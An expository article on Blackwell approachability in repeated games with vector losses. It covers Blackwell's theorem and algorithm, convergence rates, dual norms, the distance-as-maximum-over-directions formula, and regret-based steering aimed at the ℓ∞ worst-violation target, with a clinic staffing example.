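# Blackwell approachability and the choice of distance: dual norms, worst-case constraint violation and the ℓ∞ target

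## The game with vector losses and Blackwell's theorem

Blackwell approachability is a part of game theory that studies repeated games in which one player, the learner, suffers several losses at once. In each round, the learner and an opponent each choose an action, and the two actions together determine a list of losses. The learner wants the average of these lists to end up in some acceptable region, however the opponent plays. The statistician David Blackwell founded the theory in *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (*Pacific Journal of Mathematics*, 1956), and researchers have since used it to build forecasting rules and learning algorithms.

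The classical theory uses Euclidean distance to measure how close an average is to a region. This is convenient for the proofs, but other distances are possible. With a hundred losses to keep low, a small Euclidean distance and a small worst excess are different guarantees, so a learner who cares about the worst excess may do better with another distance.

### The game

Each morning, a clinic manager divides a fixed staff between the front desk, the phones and home visits, without knowing how the day's demand will be split among them. Let p = (p₁, p₂, p₃) be the shares of staff and y = (y₁, y₂, y₃) the shares of demand. The loss for service i is yᵢ − pᵢ, which is positive when the service has more work than its staff can do and negative when it has staff to spare. The manager can accept a bad day on the phones, but not a service that is overloaded on average over many months, and spare staff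 at one service does not make up for overload at another.

In round t of the general game, the learner picks an action pₜ from a convex, closed and bounded set, the adversary picks yₜ from another such set, and the learner suffers the loss vector u(pₜ, yₜ), which has d coordinates. The function u is linear in each argument, meaning that a half-and-half mixture of two actions produces the average of their two loss vectors. The learner picks pₜ without knowing yₜ. In *Blackwell approachability and regret minimization on simplex domains* (Farina, 2021), the adversary's choice can depend on all of the learner's actions so far, including pₜ.

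Often the learner has a finite set of actions and picks one at random in each round. Then p is a probability distribution over the actions and u(p, y) is the expected loss vector. The learner actually incurs the loss of the action drawn, but Shimkin (2018), in *An Online Convex Optimization Approach to Blackwell's Approachability*, points out that the average actual and average expected losses differ by only about 1/√T after T rounds, which is no worse than the error the learner has to accept anyway.

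Let ūₜ denote the average loss vector after t rounds. The learner wants the distance from ūₜ to a closed convex target set S to shrink to zero whatever the adversary does. S is approachable if the learner has a strategy that achieves this. Perchet (2013), in *Approachability, Regret and Calibration*, requires the convergence to be uniform, meaning that for every tolerance, the average must stay within that tolerance of S after some number of rounds that doesn't depend on the adversary's strategy. For the clinic, S is the nonpositive orthant, the set of vectors with no positive coordinate. If ūₜ is in S, no service was overloaded on average.

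The goal concerns only averages, so a manager can reach it despite terrible weeks on the phones, as long as better weeks offset them.

### Why a single round is not enough

Long before Blackwell, John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 settled the case of a single loss, where one player's loss is the other's gain and both may randomize. If the learner can answer each mixed action y of the adversary with one that keeps the expected loss at or below c, then some single mixed action keeps it at or below c against every y. Rigollet and Forrow (2015), in *Mathematics of Machine Learning*, call this action a "silver bullet" strategy. Knowing the adversary's mixed action in advance therefore does not lower the loss the learner can guarantee. In 1958 Maurice Sion extended the theorem to convex, closed and bounded action sets (one of the two need not be bounded) and to losses that are convex in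 the learner's action and concave in the adversary's. This covers losses that are linear in each.

With vector losses, unlike in the scalar case, the learner may be able to answer every known y with a loss vector in S and still have no single action that puts the loss vector in S against all y. *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan, 2010) gives a simple example. The learner chooses p and the opponent chooses y, both between 0 and 1. The loss vector is u(p, y) = (p, y), and the target S is the diagonal, where the two coordinates are equal. A learner who knows y can reach the diagonal by playing p = y, but a learner who must commit to p beforehand reaches it only if y = p.

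The diagonal is the intersection of two half-planes, p ≤ y and p ≥ y. The learner can enforce the first by playing 0 and the second by playing 1. Each half-plane constrains a single number, the difference of the coordinates, so the minimax theorem applies to it. But the two half-planes require different actions, and the learner can play only one per round, so it cannot guarantee a point on the diagonal. The clinic has the same problem. Shares add up to one, so the three losses add up to zero, and the clinic can avoid any overload on a given day only by matching the demand exactly.

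Over many rounds the learner can alternate between the two needs. In the diagonal game, Rigollet and Forrow let the learner copy the adversary's previous move, pₜ = yₜ₋₁. The averages of the first and second coordinates are then taken over the same numbers except at the two ends of the sequence, so they differ by at most 1/T after T rounds, and the average loss vector converges to the diagonal. The same holds for a manager who staffs the clinic by yesterday's demand. When the daily overloads are summed, each day's demand cancels against the next day's staffing, so any service's average overload is at most 1/T.

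Copying works here because the loss splits into a part that the learner controls and a part that the adversary controls, but it does not work in general. Suppose the learner chooses p and the adversary chooses y, both between −1 and 1, the loss is the product p·y, and the target is the set of nonpositive numbers. If the learner always plays the negative of the adversary's previous move and the adversary alternates between −1 and 1, the loss is 1 in every round from the second on. The learner could have kept the loss at 0 by playing 0 throughout. A general strategy therefore has to rely on something other than the adversary's last move.

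Repetition alone doesn't help the learner either, because the gain comes from reacting to past rounds. Katz's *Infinitely Repeatable Games*, a paper drawn from a 1959 doctoral thesis that Blackwell supervised, studies how the approachable sets depend on what the learner knows. If the learner receives no information about the adversary's choices, a closed set is approachable only when some fixed action keeps every expected loss vector inside it, which is the same demanding condition as in the one-round game.

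### The theorem and its two conditions

For vectors θ and x, ⟨θ, x⟩ is their inner product, the sum of the products θᵢxᵢ. The support function h_S(θ) is the largest value of ⟨θ, s⟩ over all s in S. The halfspace of all z with ⟨θ, z⟩ ≤ h_S(θ) is therefore the smallest one with normal vector θ that contains S. If S extends without limit in the direction θ, then h_S(θ) is infinite and no such halfspace exists.

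Blackwell's theorem, in the form in which Shimkin gives it, is this. A closed convex set S is approachable if and only if either of two equivalent conditions holds:

- **The halfspace condition.** For every direction θ the learner has an action p with ⟨θ, u(p, y)⟩ ≤ h_S(θ) for all y. In words, the learner can enforce any one halfspace that contains S.
- **The response condition.** For every action y of the adversary the learner has an action p with u(p, y) in S.

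The response condition is too weak in a single round but is enough for the average over many rounds. It is usually also the easier condition to check, and for the clinic, matching the demand satisfies it. The learner's strategy comes from the halfspace condition. Abernethy and colleagues describe the halfspace version as Blackwell's main theorem and the response version as essentially a corollary, and Katz had already credited the 1956 paper with proving the response version. The names are not used consistently in the literature, and *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (Paxton, 2026) calls the halfspace condition "response-satisfiable". The theorem still holds because the conditions are equivalent, but this label makes a proof that goes from one to the other hard to follow.

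The proof of equivalence, which follows Abernethy and colleagues, takes Sion's theorem in one direction and a separating plane in the other. Suppose the response condition holds, and fix a direction θ. Whatever y is, the learner has an answer with u(p, y) in S, and every point of S satisfies the inequality ⟨θ, s⟩ ≤ h_S(θ). Hence

max over y of min over p of ⟨θ, u(p, y)⟩ ≤ h_S(θ).

The expression ⟨θ, u(p, y)⟩ is a single number, linear in p and linear in y. Sion's theorem therefore lets the maximum and the minimum change places:

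min over p of max over y of ⟨θ, u(p, y)⟩ ≤ h_S(θ).

The action p that attains this minimum enforces the halfspace against every y. That is the halfspace condition.

Now suppose the response condition fails, so that for some action y₀, no learner action p puts u(p, y₀) in S. The vectors u(p, y₀), taken over all p, form a convex, closed and bounded set that is disjoint from S. A hyperplane therefore strictly separates the two sets, so some halfspace contains S and none of the vectors u(p, y₀). The learner cannot enforce that halfspace, because every p fails against y₀.

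The same y₀ shows why the conditions are necessary for approachability. If the adversary plays y₀ in every round, the average loss vector is u(p̄, y₀) by linearity, where p̄ is the average of the learner's actions. This vector stays at least a fixed positive distance from S.

The conditions are also sufficient when S is convex. This is the deeper half of the theorem, and Blackwell proved it with an explicit strategy. For sets that are not convex, Perchet presents a weaker result of Blackwell's. Such a set S is approachable if, for every point outside it, there are a nearest point of S and an action of the learner such that the plane through the nearest point, perpendicular to the line joining the two points, separates the outside point from all expected losses possible under that action. Xavier Spinat later showed that this condition is also almost necessary.

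### Blackwell's algorithm

The learner keeps track of the average loss vector and does the following in each round.

1. Compute the average ūₜ of the loss vectors so far. If it lies in S, play any action.
2. Otherwise find πₜ, the Euclidean projection of ūₜ onto S, which is the point of S closest to ūₜ.
3. Take as steering direction θₜ = ūₜ − πₜ, the arrow from the projection to the average.
4. Treat ⟨θₜ, u(p, y)⟩ as the loss of an ordinary game with one number at stake, and play the learner's minimax action in it, the p for which the largest value over all y is as small as possible.

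The halfspace condition guarantees that the action in step 4 keeps ⟨θₜ, u(p, y)⟩ at or below h_S(θₜ). Abernethy and colleagues use the term "halfspace oracle" for a procedure that takes θ and returns such an action. For finite action sets the oracle can be a linear program, as Shimkin notes, and often the action can be written down by hand. The learner doesn't need to see the adversary's actions, since, as Perchet observes, the strategy depends only on the past loss vectors.

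In the clinic, projecting a vector onto the nonpositive orthant replaces each positive coordinate with zero, so θₜ contains the positive average overloads and zeros elsewhere. The manager needs θ₁p₁ + θ₂p₂ + θ₃p₃ to be at least θ₁y₁ + θ₂y₂ + θ₃y₃ for every possible demand y, and in the worst case all demand falls on the service with the largest θᵢ. The manager must therefore send the whole staff to the service with the largest average overload so far.

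Suppose that after nine days the average loss is (0.2, 0.1, −0.3). The projection is (0, 0, −0.3) and the steering direction is (0.2, 0.1, 0), so on the tenth day everybody works at the front desk. The adversary chooses a day on which every patient telephones. The loss vector is (−1, 1, 0), and the new average is (0.08, 0.19, −0.27). The average phone loss nearly doubled, yet the Euclidean distance to the target fell from about 0.224 to about 0.206. The algorithm controls a weighted sum of the losses, with weights θₜ, rather than each coordinate separately, and the distance fell because on the tenth day that sum was 0.2·(−1) + 0.1·1 = −0.1. If the phone loss remains the largest, the weights will shift toward it.

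### The 1/√T rate

Let dₜ be the Euclidean distance from ūₜ to S, and uₜ₊₁ the loss vector of the next round. Since πₜ is a point of S, the new distance dₜ₊₁ is no larger than the distance from ūₜ₊₁ to πₜ. The new average is a mixture of the old average, with weight t/(t+1), and the new loss vector, with weight 1/(t+1), so

ūₜ₊₁ − πₜ = t/(t+1) · (ūₜ − πₜ) + 1/(t+1) · (uₜ₊₁ − πₜ).

Squaring the lengths and multiplying by (t+1)² gives

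(t+1)² dₜ₊₁² ≤ t² dₜ² + ‖uₜ₊₁ − πₜ‖² + 2t ⟨ūₜ − πₜ, uₜ₊₁ − πₜ⟩.

The inner product in the last term equals ⟨θₜ, uₜ₊₁⟩ − ⟨θₜ, πₜ⟩. The projection πₜ is the point of S furthest in the direction θₜ, so ⟨θₜ, πₜ⟩ equals h_S(θₜ), and the learner chose an action that keeps ⟨θₜ, uₜ₊₁⟩ at or below this value whatever the adversary does. The last term is therefore at most zero and can be dropped. If D is an upper bound on the length of uₜ₊₁ − πₜ, then t² dₜ² grows by at most D² per round. After T rounds it is at most T·D², and dividing by T² and taking the square root gives a distance of at most D/√T.

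Without the minimax action, the cross term could be positive in every round, and its factor of 2t would soon make it much larger than the other terms. The minimax action prevents this, so the errors accumulate only through their squares, as in a random walk, whose distance from the origin after T steps is also of order √T.

Rigollet and Forrow assume that all loss vectors and all points of S have length at most R, so D = 2R and the bound is 2R/√T. An unbounded target like the orthant causes no difficulty, because Perchet shows that replacing S by the part of it in the convex hull of the possible loss vectors does not change whether it is approachable. For the actual losses of a learner who randomizes, Perchet shows that the expected distance after n rounds is at most 2√(κ/n), where κ is the largest squared length of a loss vector, and that the probability of the distance reaching η at any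 time from round n on is at most 8κ/(η²n). Shimkin proves that the algorithm achieves a much faster rate, of order (log T)/T, if the boundary of S is smooth, but the boundary of the nonpositive orthant has corners.

The constant D deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets, because it can grow with the number of losses d. If each loss lies between −1 and 1, a loss vector can be as long as √d, and D can reach 2√d. The bound then becomes 2√(d/T), so a hundred times as many losses require a hundred times as many rounds to keep the same bound.

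### Where the geometry is Euclidean

The proof uses Euclidean geometry in two places. First, it expands the square into two squares and a cross term, which works because the Euclidean norm comes from an inner product. Second, it uses the fact that the arrow from the projection to the average is perpendicular to a plane that touches S, with all of S on the far side. Other ways to measure distance lack both properties.

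A norm assigns a length to each vector. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute values of the coordinates, the ℓ2 or Euclidean norm takes the square root of the sum of their squares, and the ℓ∞ norm takes the largest absolute value. For the vector (3, −4, 0) these are 7, 5 and 4. Under a given norm, the distance from a point x to a set is the smallest length of x − s over points s in the set. The clinic's average of (0.2, 0.1, −0.3) has ℓ1 distance 0.3 from the nonpositive orthant, which is the total overload, and ℓ∞ distance 0.2, which is the overload of the worst service.

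With the ℓ∞ distance, steps 2 and 3 of Blackwell's algorithm can produce a halfspace that does not contain the orthant S. For example, with two losses and the average (0.2, 0.1), the nearest point of S is not unique, since every point (0, s) with s between −0.1 and 0 is at distance 0.2. If the learner picks (0, −0.1), the arrow from there to the average is (0.2, 0.2), and the halfspace with this normal vector through (0, −0.1) consists of the points whose coordinates sum to at most −0.1. The origin is in S but not in this halfspace, because its coordinates sum to 0. The halfspace condition covers only halfspaces that contain S, so the learner may have no action that enforces this one.

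Approachability doesn't depend on the norm. The ℓ∞ length of a vector with d coordinates is at most its ℓ2 length, which is at most √d times the ℓ∞ length, so if the distance to the target goes to zero in one norm, it does in the other. The norm does affect the speed of convergence and how that speed depends on d. Perchet proves that the theory doesn't require the Euclidean framework, and obtains approachability in the ℓ∞ norm from a strategy that generalizes exponential weights, a standard learning method that gives each option a weight exponential in its past performance.

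Steering in another norm requires its dual norm. The dual norm of θ is the largest value of ⟨θ, x⟩ over all vectors x of norm at most 1, and the vectors θ whose dual norm is at most 1 form the dual ball. In the earlier example θ = (3, −4, 0), if each coordinate of x must lie between −1 and 1, the maximum is 7, attained at x = (1, −1, 0). This is the ℓ1 norm of θ, and in general the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1. If instead the absolute values of the coordinates of x may sum to at most 1, the maximum is 4, attained at x = (0, −1, 0). This is the ℓ∞ norm of θ, and in general the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞. The Euclidean norm, which is 5 for this θ, is its own dual, and this is one reason the distinction does not appear in Blackwell's algorithm. *Refined approachability algorithms and application to regret minimization with global costs* (2020) combines the dual norm with Sion's theorem to write the distance to a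 cone as a maximum over directions θ in the dual ball.

### Regret, online linear optimization and regularizers

A learner guided by directions must choose a new one each round before seeing the next loss vector. This is a case of online linear optimization, in which the learner each round chooses a point w from a fixed, bounded convex set, then sees a vector f and incurs the loss ⟨f, w⟩. For example, an investor faces such a problem when splitting a budget between two funds each day before learning how much each will lose.

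No learner can promise a low total, because the adversary may make every choice expensive. The usual yardstick, which goes back to James Hannan in the 1950s, is regret: the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best alternative in a stated class, judged in hindsight. If the two funds lose (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1) on three days, the investor who always splits the budget evenly loses 1.5 in total, the first fund alone would have lost 1, and the regret against the better single fund is 0.5. Abernethy and colleagues speak of a no-regret algorithm when the regret over T rounds grows no faster than √T, so that the regret per round goes to zero. (Minimizing regret over a finite list of actions is itself an approachability problem, with one coordinate for each action.)

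The obvious algorithm, follow-the-leader, plays the point that would have been best on the losses so far, but it can fail badly. Let w be a number between −1 and 1, and let the losses be 0.5·w in the first round and then −w, w, −w, w and so on. The sum of past coefficients alternates between 0.5 and −0.5, so the leader alternates between −1 and 1, and the learner's loss is 1 in every round after the first. Playing w = 0 throughout would have given a total loss of 0, so the regret is about T.

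The learner can prevent the jumping by adding a regularizer to the past losses before minimizing. A regularizer is a strongly convex function, meaning one that curves upward at least as much as some fixed multiple of the squared norm. In the example, the learner can add w²·√T/2. The minimizer is then −1/√T times the sum of past coefficients, so it moves between −0.5/√T and 0.5/√T, and the learner loses 0.5/√T per round, or about √T/2 in total. The most common regularizer is the squared Euclidean norm. When w is a list of probabilities, another is the negative entropy, the sum of wᵢ·log wᵢ, which produces exponential weights.

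Shimkin found that Blackwell's algorithm belongs to this family. Its steering direction, scaled to length 1, is exactly the leader, meaning the direction in the Euclidean unit ball that would have been best against the losses so far, after subtracting h_S(θ) in each round. (This term is convex in θ but not always linear, so the setting has to be extended slightly.) Blackwell's learner still avoids the failure of follow-the-leader because it is implicitly regularized. Adding a Euclidean regularizer would change the length of the best θ but not its direction, and the minimax action in step 4 depends only on the direction. Abernethy and colleagues had already shown that the projection is unnecessary, since any no-regret algorithm for online linear optimization can supply the steering directions. They also showed that any approachability algorithm can be used to build a no-regret algorithm.

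## Distance to a set as a maximum over directions

An online optimizer can supply steering directions because the distance from a point to a convex set is itself a maximum over directions. Fix a norm ‖·‖ with dual norm ‖·‖\*, and let dist(z, S) be the smallest value of ‖z − s‖ over all points s in S. If S is closed and convex, then for every point z

dist(z, S) = max over θ with ‖θ‖\* ≤ 1 of [⟨θ, z⟩ − h_S(θ)].

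The bracket is the amount by which z overshoots the halfspace ⟨θ, x⟩ ≤ h_S(θ), so the distance is the largest overshoot over all halfspaces that contain S. The condition ‖θ‖\* ≤ 1 puts the halfspaces on a common scale, since otherwise doubling θ would double the overshoot.

For example, let S be the interval from 0 to 1 on the number line, and let z = 3. For θ between 0 and 1, h_S(θ) = θ, so the bracket is 3θ − θ = 2θ, which reaches its maximum of 2 at θ = 1. For negative θ, h_S(θ) = 0, so the bracket is 3θ, which is negative. If z lies in S, the bracket is never positive, and θ = 0 gives the correct distance of 0. Directions in which h_S(θ) is infinite make the bracket −∞, so they cannot attain the maximum.

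### Why the formula holds

Half of the proof takes one line and works for any set, convex or not. For any s in S and any θ in the dual ball,

⟨θ, z⟩ − h_S(θ) ≤ ⟨θ, z⟩ − ⟨θ, s⟩ = ⟨θ, z − s⟩ ≤ ‖z − s‖.

The first inequality holds because h_S(θ) is at least ⟨θ, s⟩, and the last follows from the definition of the dual norm. Since s was arbitrary, the left side is at most dist(z, S), so every direction gives a lower bound on the distance.

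It remains to show that some direction attains the distance. The starting point is that a norm is the dual of its own dual, so ‖x‖ is the largest value of ⟨θ, x⟩ over the dual ball. Hence

dist(z, S) = min over s in S of max over θ of ⟨θ, z − s⟩.

Shimkin now applies Sion's minimax theorem to swap the minimum and the maximum. The theorem applies because ⟨θ, z − s⟩ is linear in s and in θ separately, the dual ball is convex, closed and bounded, and S is convex and closed. For a fixed θ, the smallest value of ⟨θ, z − s⟩ over s in S is ⟨θ, z⟩ − h_S(θ), which gives the formula.

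The convexity of S matters only in this exchange, but without it the formula can fail. For example, let S = {−1, 1} and z = 0. The distance from z to S is 1, but the support function of S is |θ|, so the bracket is −|θ| and its maximum is 0. A set and its convex hull have the same support function, so the formula gives the distance to the interval [−1, 1], which contains z.

The formula also has a geometric proof, which identifies the maximizing θ. Suppose z is at distance r > 0 from S. The open ball of radius r around z, measured in the chosen norm, contains no point of S. Since both sets are convex, some hyperplane separates them. Let θ be its normal vector, pointing towards z and scaled to dual norm 1. The infimum of ⟨θ, x⟩ over the ball is ⟨θ, z⟩ − r, which is at least h_S(θ) because the hyperplane separates the ball from S. So the bracket for θ is at least r.

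This proof also gives the right halfspace for the ℓ∞ example in the previous section, where the arrow from a nearest point gave a wrong one. The ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.2 around the average (0.2, 0.1) is a square whose left edge lies on the vertical axis. That axis separates the ball from the nonpositive orthant, so θ = (1, 0) and the halfspace is the set of points whose first loss is at most 0, which does contain the orthant.

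### Cones and the nonpositive orthant

The formula becomes simpler when S is a closed convex cone, which means that it contains every nonnegative multiple of each of its points. If ⟨θ, s⟩ is positive for some s in S, then larger multiples of s make it as large as one likes, and h_S(θ) is infinite. Otherwise the largest value is 0, which s = 0 attains. The directions of the second kind, those with ⟨θ, s⟩ ≤ 0 for every s in S, form the polar cone of S, written S°. Hence

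dist(z, S) = max over θ in S° with ‖θ‖\* ≤ 1 of ⟨θ, z⟩.

The nonpositive orthant is such a cone, and its polar cone is the set of vectors with nonnegative coordinates. If θ has no negative coordinate, then ⟨θ, s⟩ ≤ 0 for every s in the orthant, whereas a negative coordinate would make ⟨θ, s⟩ positive for some s with a very negative value in that coordinate. So θ is a list of nonnegative weights on the d constraints, and the norm determines only how large those weights can be.

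- **ℓ∞ distance.** The dual norm is ℓ1, so the weights sum to at most 1. A weighted sum ⟨θ, z⟩ is largest when all the weight is on the largest coordinate, or when there is no weight at all if no coordinate is positive. The distance is max(0, max zᵢ), the worst violation.
- **ℓ2 distance.** The squares of the weights sum to at most 1. Let z₊ be the positive part of z, which has zeros in place of the negative coordinates. Then ⟨θ, z⟩ ≤ ⟨θ, z₊⟩ ≤ ‖z₊‖ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, with equality when θ is z₊ divided by its length. The distance is the length of z₊.
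- **ℓ1 distance.** The dual norm is ℓ∞, so each weight lies between 0 and 1 separately. The best θ has a 1 for every positive coordinate and a 0 for every negative one. The distance is the sum of the positive coordinates.

For example, the average loss vector z = (0.3, −0.2, 0.1) violates the first constraint by 0.3 and the third by 0.1, and satisfies the second with 0.2 to spare.

| Distance | Maximizing θ | Calculation | Value |
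|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (1, 0, 0) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| ℓ2 | about (0.949, 0, 0.316) | √(0.09 + 0.01) | about 0.316 |
| ℓ1 | (1, 0, 1) | 0.3 + 0.1 | 0.4 |

The spare 0.2 in the second constraint doesn't reduce any of the three distances, since a positive weight on that constraint would only lower the sum. The distances differ in how they treat the smaller violation. If the third coordinate rises from 0.1 to 0.11, the ℓ∞ distance stays the same, the ℓ2 distance rises by about 0.003 and the ℓ1 distance rises by 0.01. To first order, each change is 0.01 times the third coordinate of the maximizing direction θ. Shimkin shows that, in general, the maximizing directions are exactly the subgradients of the distance at z. When there is only one, it is the ordinary gradient.

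### From directions to actions

The formula expresses the final distance as the best total that a single direction could have achieved in hindsight. Regret has the same kind of benchmark, so an optimizer with low regret can steer the game. In each round t:

1. The optimizer proposes a direction θₜ in the dual ball, based on past loss vectors.
2. The halfspace oracle returns an action pₜ for which ⟨θₜ, u(pₜ, y)⟩ ≤ h_S(θₜ) against every y.
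3. The learner plays pₜ, observes the loss vector uₜ, and passes the optimizer the loss function fₜ(θ) = h_S(θ) − ⟨θ, uₜ⟩.

The minus sign makes the optimizer favor directions in which the past loss vectors overshoot the target. If S is a cone and the optimizer is restricted to the polar cone, then h_S(θ) = 0 and the loss function is linear, so the learner only has to give the optimizer the vector −uₜ.

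The guarantee takes a few lines to prove. Let R_T be the optimizer's regret after T rounds:

R_T = Σ fₜ(θₜ) − min over θ of Σ fₜ(θ).

For a fixed θ, the sum Σ fₜ(θ) equals T·[h_S(θ) − ⟨θ, ū_T⟩]. By the distance formula, its minimum over the dual ball is −T·dist(ū_T, S). The oracle ensures that fₜ(θₜ) ≥ 0 in every round, so the first sum is at least 0. Therefore R_T ≥ T·dist(ū_T, S), or

dist(ū_T, S) ≤ R_T/T.

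If the regret grows like √T, the distance shrinks like 1/√T. The proof makes no assumption about how the adversary plays, and the norm enters only through the set from which the optimizer picks θ.

The argument loses nothing except in the step that uses the oracle. Zhao (2026), in *From Approachability Residuals to Anytime-Valid Evidence*, writes it for the Euclidean norm as an exact equation, and the same algebra works for any norm:

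dist(ū_T, S) = (1/T)·Σ [⟨θₜ, uₜ⟩ − h_S(θₜ)] + R_T/T.

The first term on the right is the average overshoot in the proposed directions. An exact oracle keeps it at or below zero, and an adversary who does not play the worst response makes it strictly negative, so the distance may be well below R_T/T. An oracle with an error of at most ε per round adds at most ε to the bound. Zhao also uses the equation for statistical testing, where the vectors may be data with no learner choosing actions. A persistently positive average overshoot is then evidence that the mean of the data lies outside S.

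The analysis so far applies to expected loss vectors. When the learner draws actions at random, Shimkin adds a zero-mean random term to the bound. This term exceeds ε in size with probability at most 6ρ²/(ε²T), where ρ is the largest Euclidean distance between the loss vectors of two learner actions against the same adversary action. The term disappears if the oracle can always answer with a deterministic action.

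### Why the optimizer needs a regularizer

Always proposing the direction that has been best so far works in the Euclidean case, where it amounts to Blackwell's algorithm, but it can fail completely in the ℓ∞ case.

Suppose the learner picks p between 0 and 1, the adversary picks y between −1 and 1, and the loss vector is ((1 − p)y, −py). The target is the nonpositive orthant in two dimensions. It is approachable because the learner can keep the loss vector in the target with p = 1 when y is positive and p = 0 when y is negative. For weights (a, b), the weighted loss is (a(1 − p) − bp)·y. The adversary can choose the sign of y, so the oracle can guarantee a nonpositive weighted loss only by making the coefficient of y zero, which means p = a/(a + b).

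The ℓ∞ leader puts all the weight on the constraint with the larger total loss. If that is the first constraint, the oracle returns p = 1, the adversary plays y = −1, and the loss vector is (0, 1). If it is the second, the oracle returns p = 0, the adversary plays y = 1, and the loss vector is (1, 0). Either way, only one total rises, by 1. After T rounds the two totals add up to T, so the worst violation is still at least 1/2.

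A regularized optimizer spreads the weight. Exponential weights start at (0.5, 0.5), so p = 0.5, and if the adversary plays y = 1, the loss vector is (0.5, −0.5). With a learning rate of 1, the new weights are proportional to e^0.5 and e^−0.5, or about (0.73, 0.27), so p is about 0.73. If the adversary then plays y = −1, the loss vector is about (−0.27, 0.73), and the average over the two rounds is about (0.12, 0.12). With the failing strategy, the average after two rounds could have been (0.5, 0.5).

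The norms behave differently because some have corners. An earlier class of algorithms, due to Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell, chooses actions using the gradient of a potential function, such as the distance to S. As Shimkin explains, their convergence proof requires this gradient to be continuous, which it is if either the norm or the boundary of S is smooth. The ℓ∞ norm and the orthant both have corners, so when two constraints are tied for the worst violation, a tiny change in the average can move the entire weight from one to the other.

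### From cones to general targets

The Euclidean distance formula is standard convex analysis, and Shimkin cites Boyd and Vandenberghe's textbook *Convex Optimization* for it. The approachability literature added a way to build algorithms from the formula, and successive versions cover more targets and distance measures.

Abernethy and colleagues proved the formula for the Euclidean distance to a convex cone without using a minimax theorem. The vector from z's projection onto the cone to z lies in the polar cone and is perpendicular to the projection, so after scaling to length 1, its inner product with z equals the distance. They combined this formula with online linear optimization over the part of the polar cone inside the unit ball.

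For a bounded target S that is not a cone, Abernethy and colleagues add a coordinate equal to 1 to every point of S and to every loss vector, and take the cone generated by the extended set. The distance to S is then at most 1 + ‖S‖ times the distance to this cone, where ‖S‖ is the length of the longest vector in S. The guarantee becomes (1 + ‖S‖)·R_T/T, which is ten times weaker than R_T/T if the longest vector has length 9. This factor comes from the construction and doesn't reflect how hard the target is to reach. They also give a non-Euclidean example, a forecasting problem in which they measure the ℓ1 distance to a small ℓ1 ball and take directions from the cube of vectors with coordinates between −1 and 1.

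Shimkin removed the extra coordinate by putting the support function into the optimizer's loss, as in step 3 above. The loss h_S(θ) − ⟨θ, uₜ⟩ is convex in θ, so any algorithm for online convex optimization can handle it. Online gradient descent, for example, moves θₜ a small step in the direction uₜ − sₜ, where sₜ is a point of S that maximizes ⟨θₜ, s⟩, and then shortens the result to length 1 if it is longer. Each round only requires maximizing a linear function over S, which can be much easier than the projection onto S that Blackwell's algorithm needs. However, the bound for gradient descent has a larger constant. It is 4√2·D/√T, compared with D/√T for Blackwell's algorithm, where D is the largest distance between a loss vector and a point of S.

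The published version of Shimkin's paper extends the method to arbitrary norms, using the minimax proof given earlier. It takes directions from the unit ball of a norm and measures distance in the dual norm, the reverse of the notation used here. It does not derive convergence rates for general norms.

### A general bound on the rate

Joon Kwon supplied explicit rates in *Refined approachability algorithms and application to regret minimization with global costs*. The target S is a closed convex cone, X is a convex, closed and bounded set of directions in its polar cone, and h is a regularizer on X. In each round the learner picks the θ in X that maximizes

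ηₜ₋₁·⟨u₁ + … + uₜ₋₁, θ⟩ − h(θ)

and asks the oracle for a matching action. The step size ηₜ controls how strongly past losses count against the regularizer. With a suitable step size, after every number of rounds T,

max over θ in X of ⟨θ, ū_T⟩ ≤ 2M·√(Δ/(K·T)).

If X is the part of the polar cone inside the dual ball, the left side is the distance from ū_T to S. On the right side:

- M is an upper bound on the size of every possible loss vector.
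- Δ is the range of the regularizer, its largest value on X minus its smallest.
- K measures how strongly the regularizer curves. Halfway between two points θ and θ′ of X, h must lie below the average of its two values by at least K/8 times ‖θ − θ′‖².

The norm in the definition of K can be any norm, but M must then be defined with its dual. Neither has to match the norm in which the learner measures distance. X alone determines the distance norm, while the other two norms are needed for the proof. A user of the bound can therefore choose the distance first, then look for a regularizer and a norm that make the right side small.

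The bound accounts for two sources of regret. The regularizer keeps θ away from the best direction in hindsight, which adds at most Δ/η_T to the total regret. The movement of θ between rounds adds at most ηₜ₋₁·M²/(2K) in round t. Decreasing the step size increases the first source and reduces the second. With ηₜ = √(ΔK/(M²t)), each source contributes at most M·√(ΔT/K) in total, and dividing their sum by T gives the bound. This step size does not depend on T, so the learner need not know the length of the game in advance. Multiplying h by a constant changes Δ and K by the same factor, so the bound stays the same.

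For the Euclidean distance, we take h(θ) = ½‖θ‖² on the part of the polar cone inside the unit ball. Then Δ is at most 1/2 and K = 1, so the bound is √2·M/√T. (The paper prints twice this constant, but its theorem gives the smaller one.) For a cone, the argument with squared distances from the previous section gives M/√T, so the general method's bound is larger by a factor of √2. With the ℓ∞ distance and negative entropy, the range Δ is only log d, so a large number of constraints increases the bound much less than in the Euclidean case.

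If the learner randomizes, the bound holds for the expected value of the left side. Kwon also proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the left side exceeds the bound by at most M·‖X‖·√(2·log(1/δ)/T), where ‖X‖ is the largest norm of a direction in X.

### Other sets of directions

The left side of Kwon's bound is a distance only for some choices of X. Kwon calls X a generator of the polar cone if it is convex, closed and bounded, and its nonnegative multiples fill the cone. If X is a generator, the maximum of ⟨θ, z⟩ over θ in X is at most 0 exactly when z lies in S. Any generator therefore gives a valid measure of failure to reach S, and the choice of generator determines what the algorithm minimizes.

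Suppose the three constraints in the earlier example have different tolerances, so that violations of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05 are equally serious. Let X contain the nonnegative weights with 0.3θ₁ + 0.1θ₂ + 0.05θ₃ ≤ 1. The maximum of ⟨θ, z⟩ is then the largest ratio of violation to tolerance. For z = (0.3, −0.2, 0.1) the ratios are 1, −2 and 2, so the third constraint is now the worst, and the maximizing θ is (0, 0, 20). To change the objective in this way, the learner only has to give the optimizer a different set. The oracle stays the same, because multiplying θ by a positive number doesn't alter the halfspace it has to enforce.

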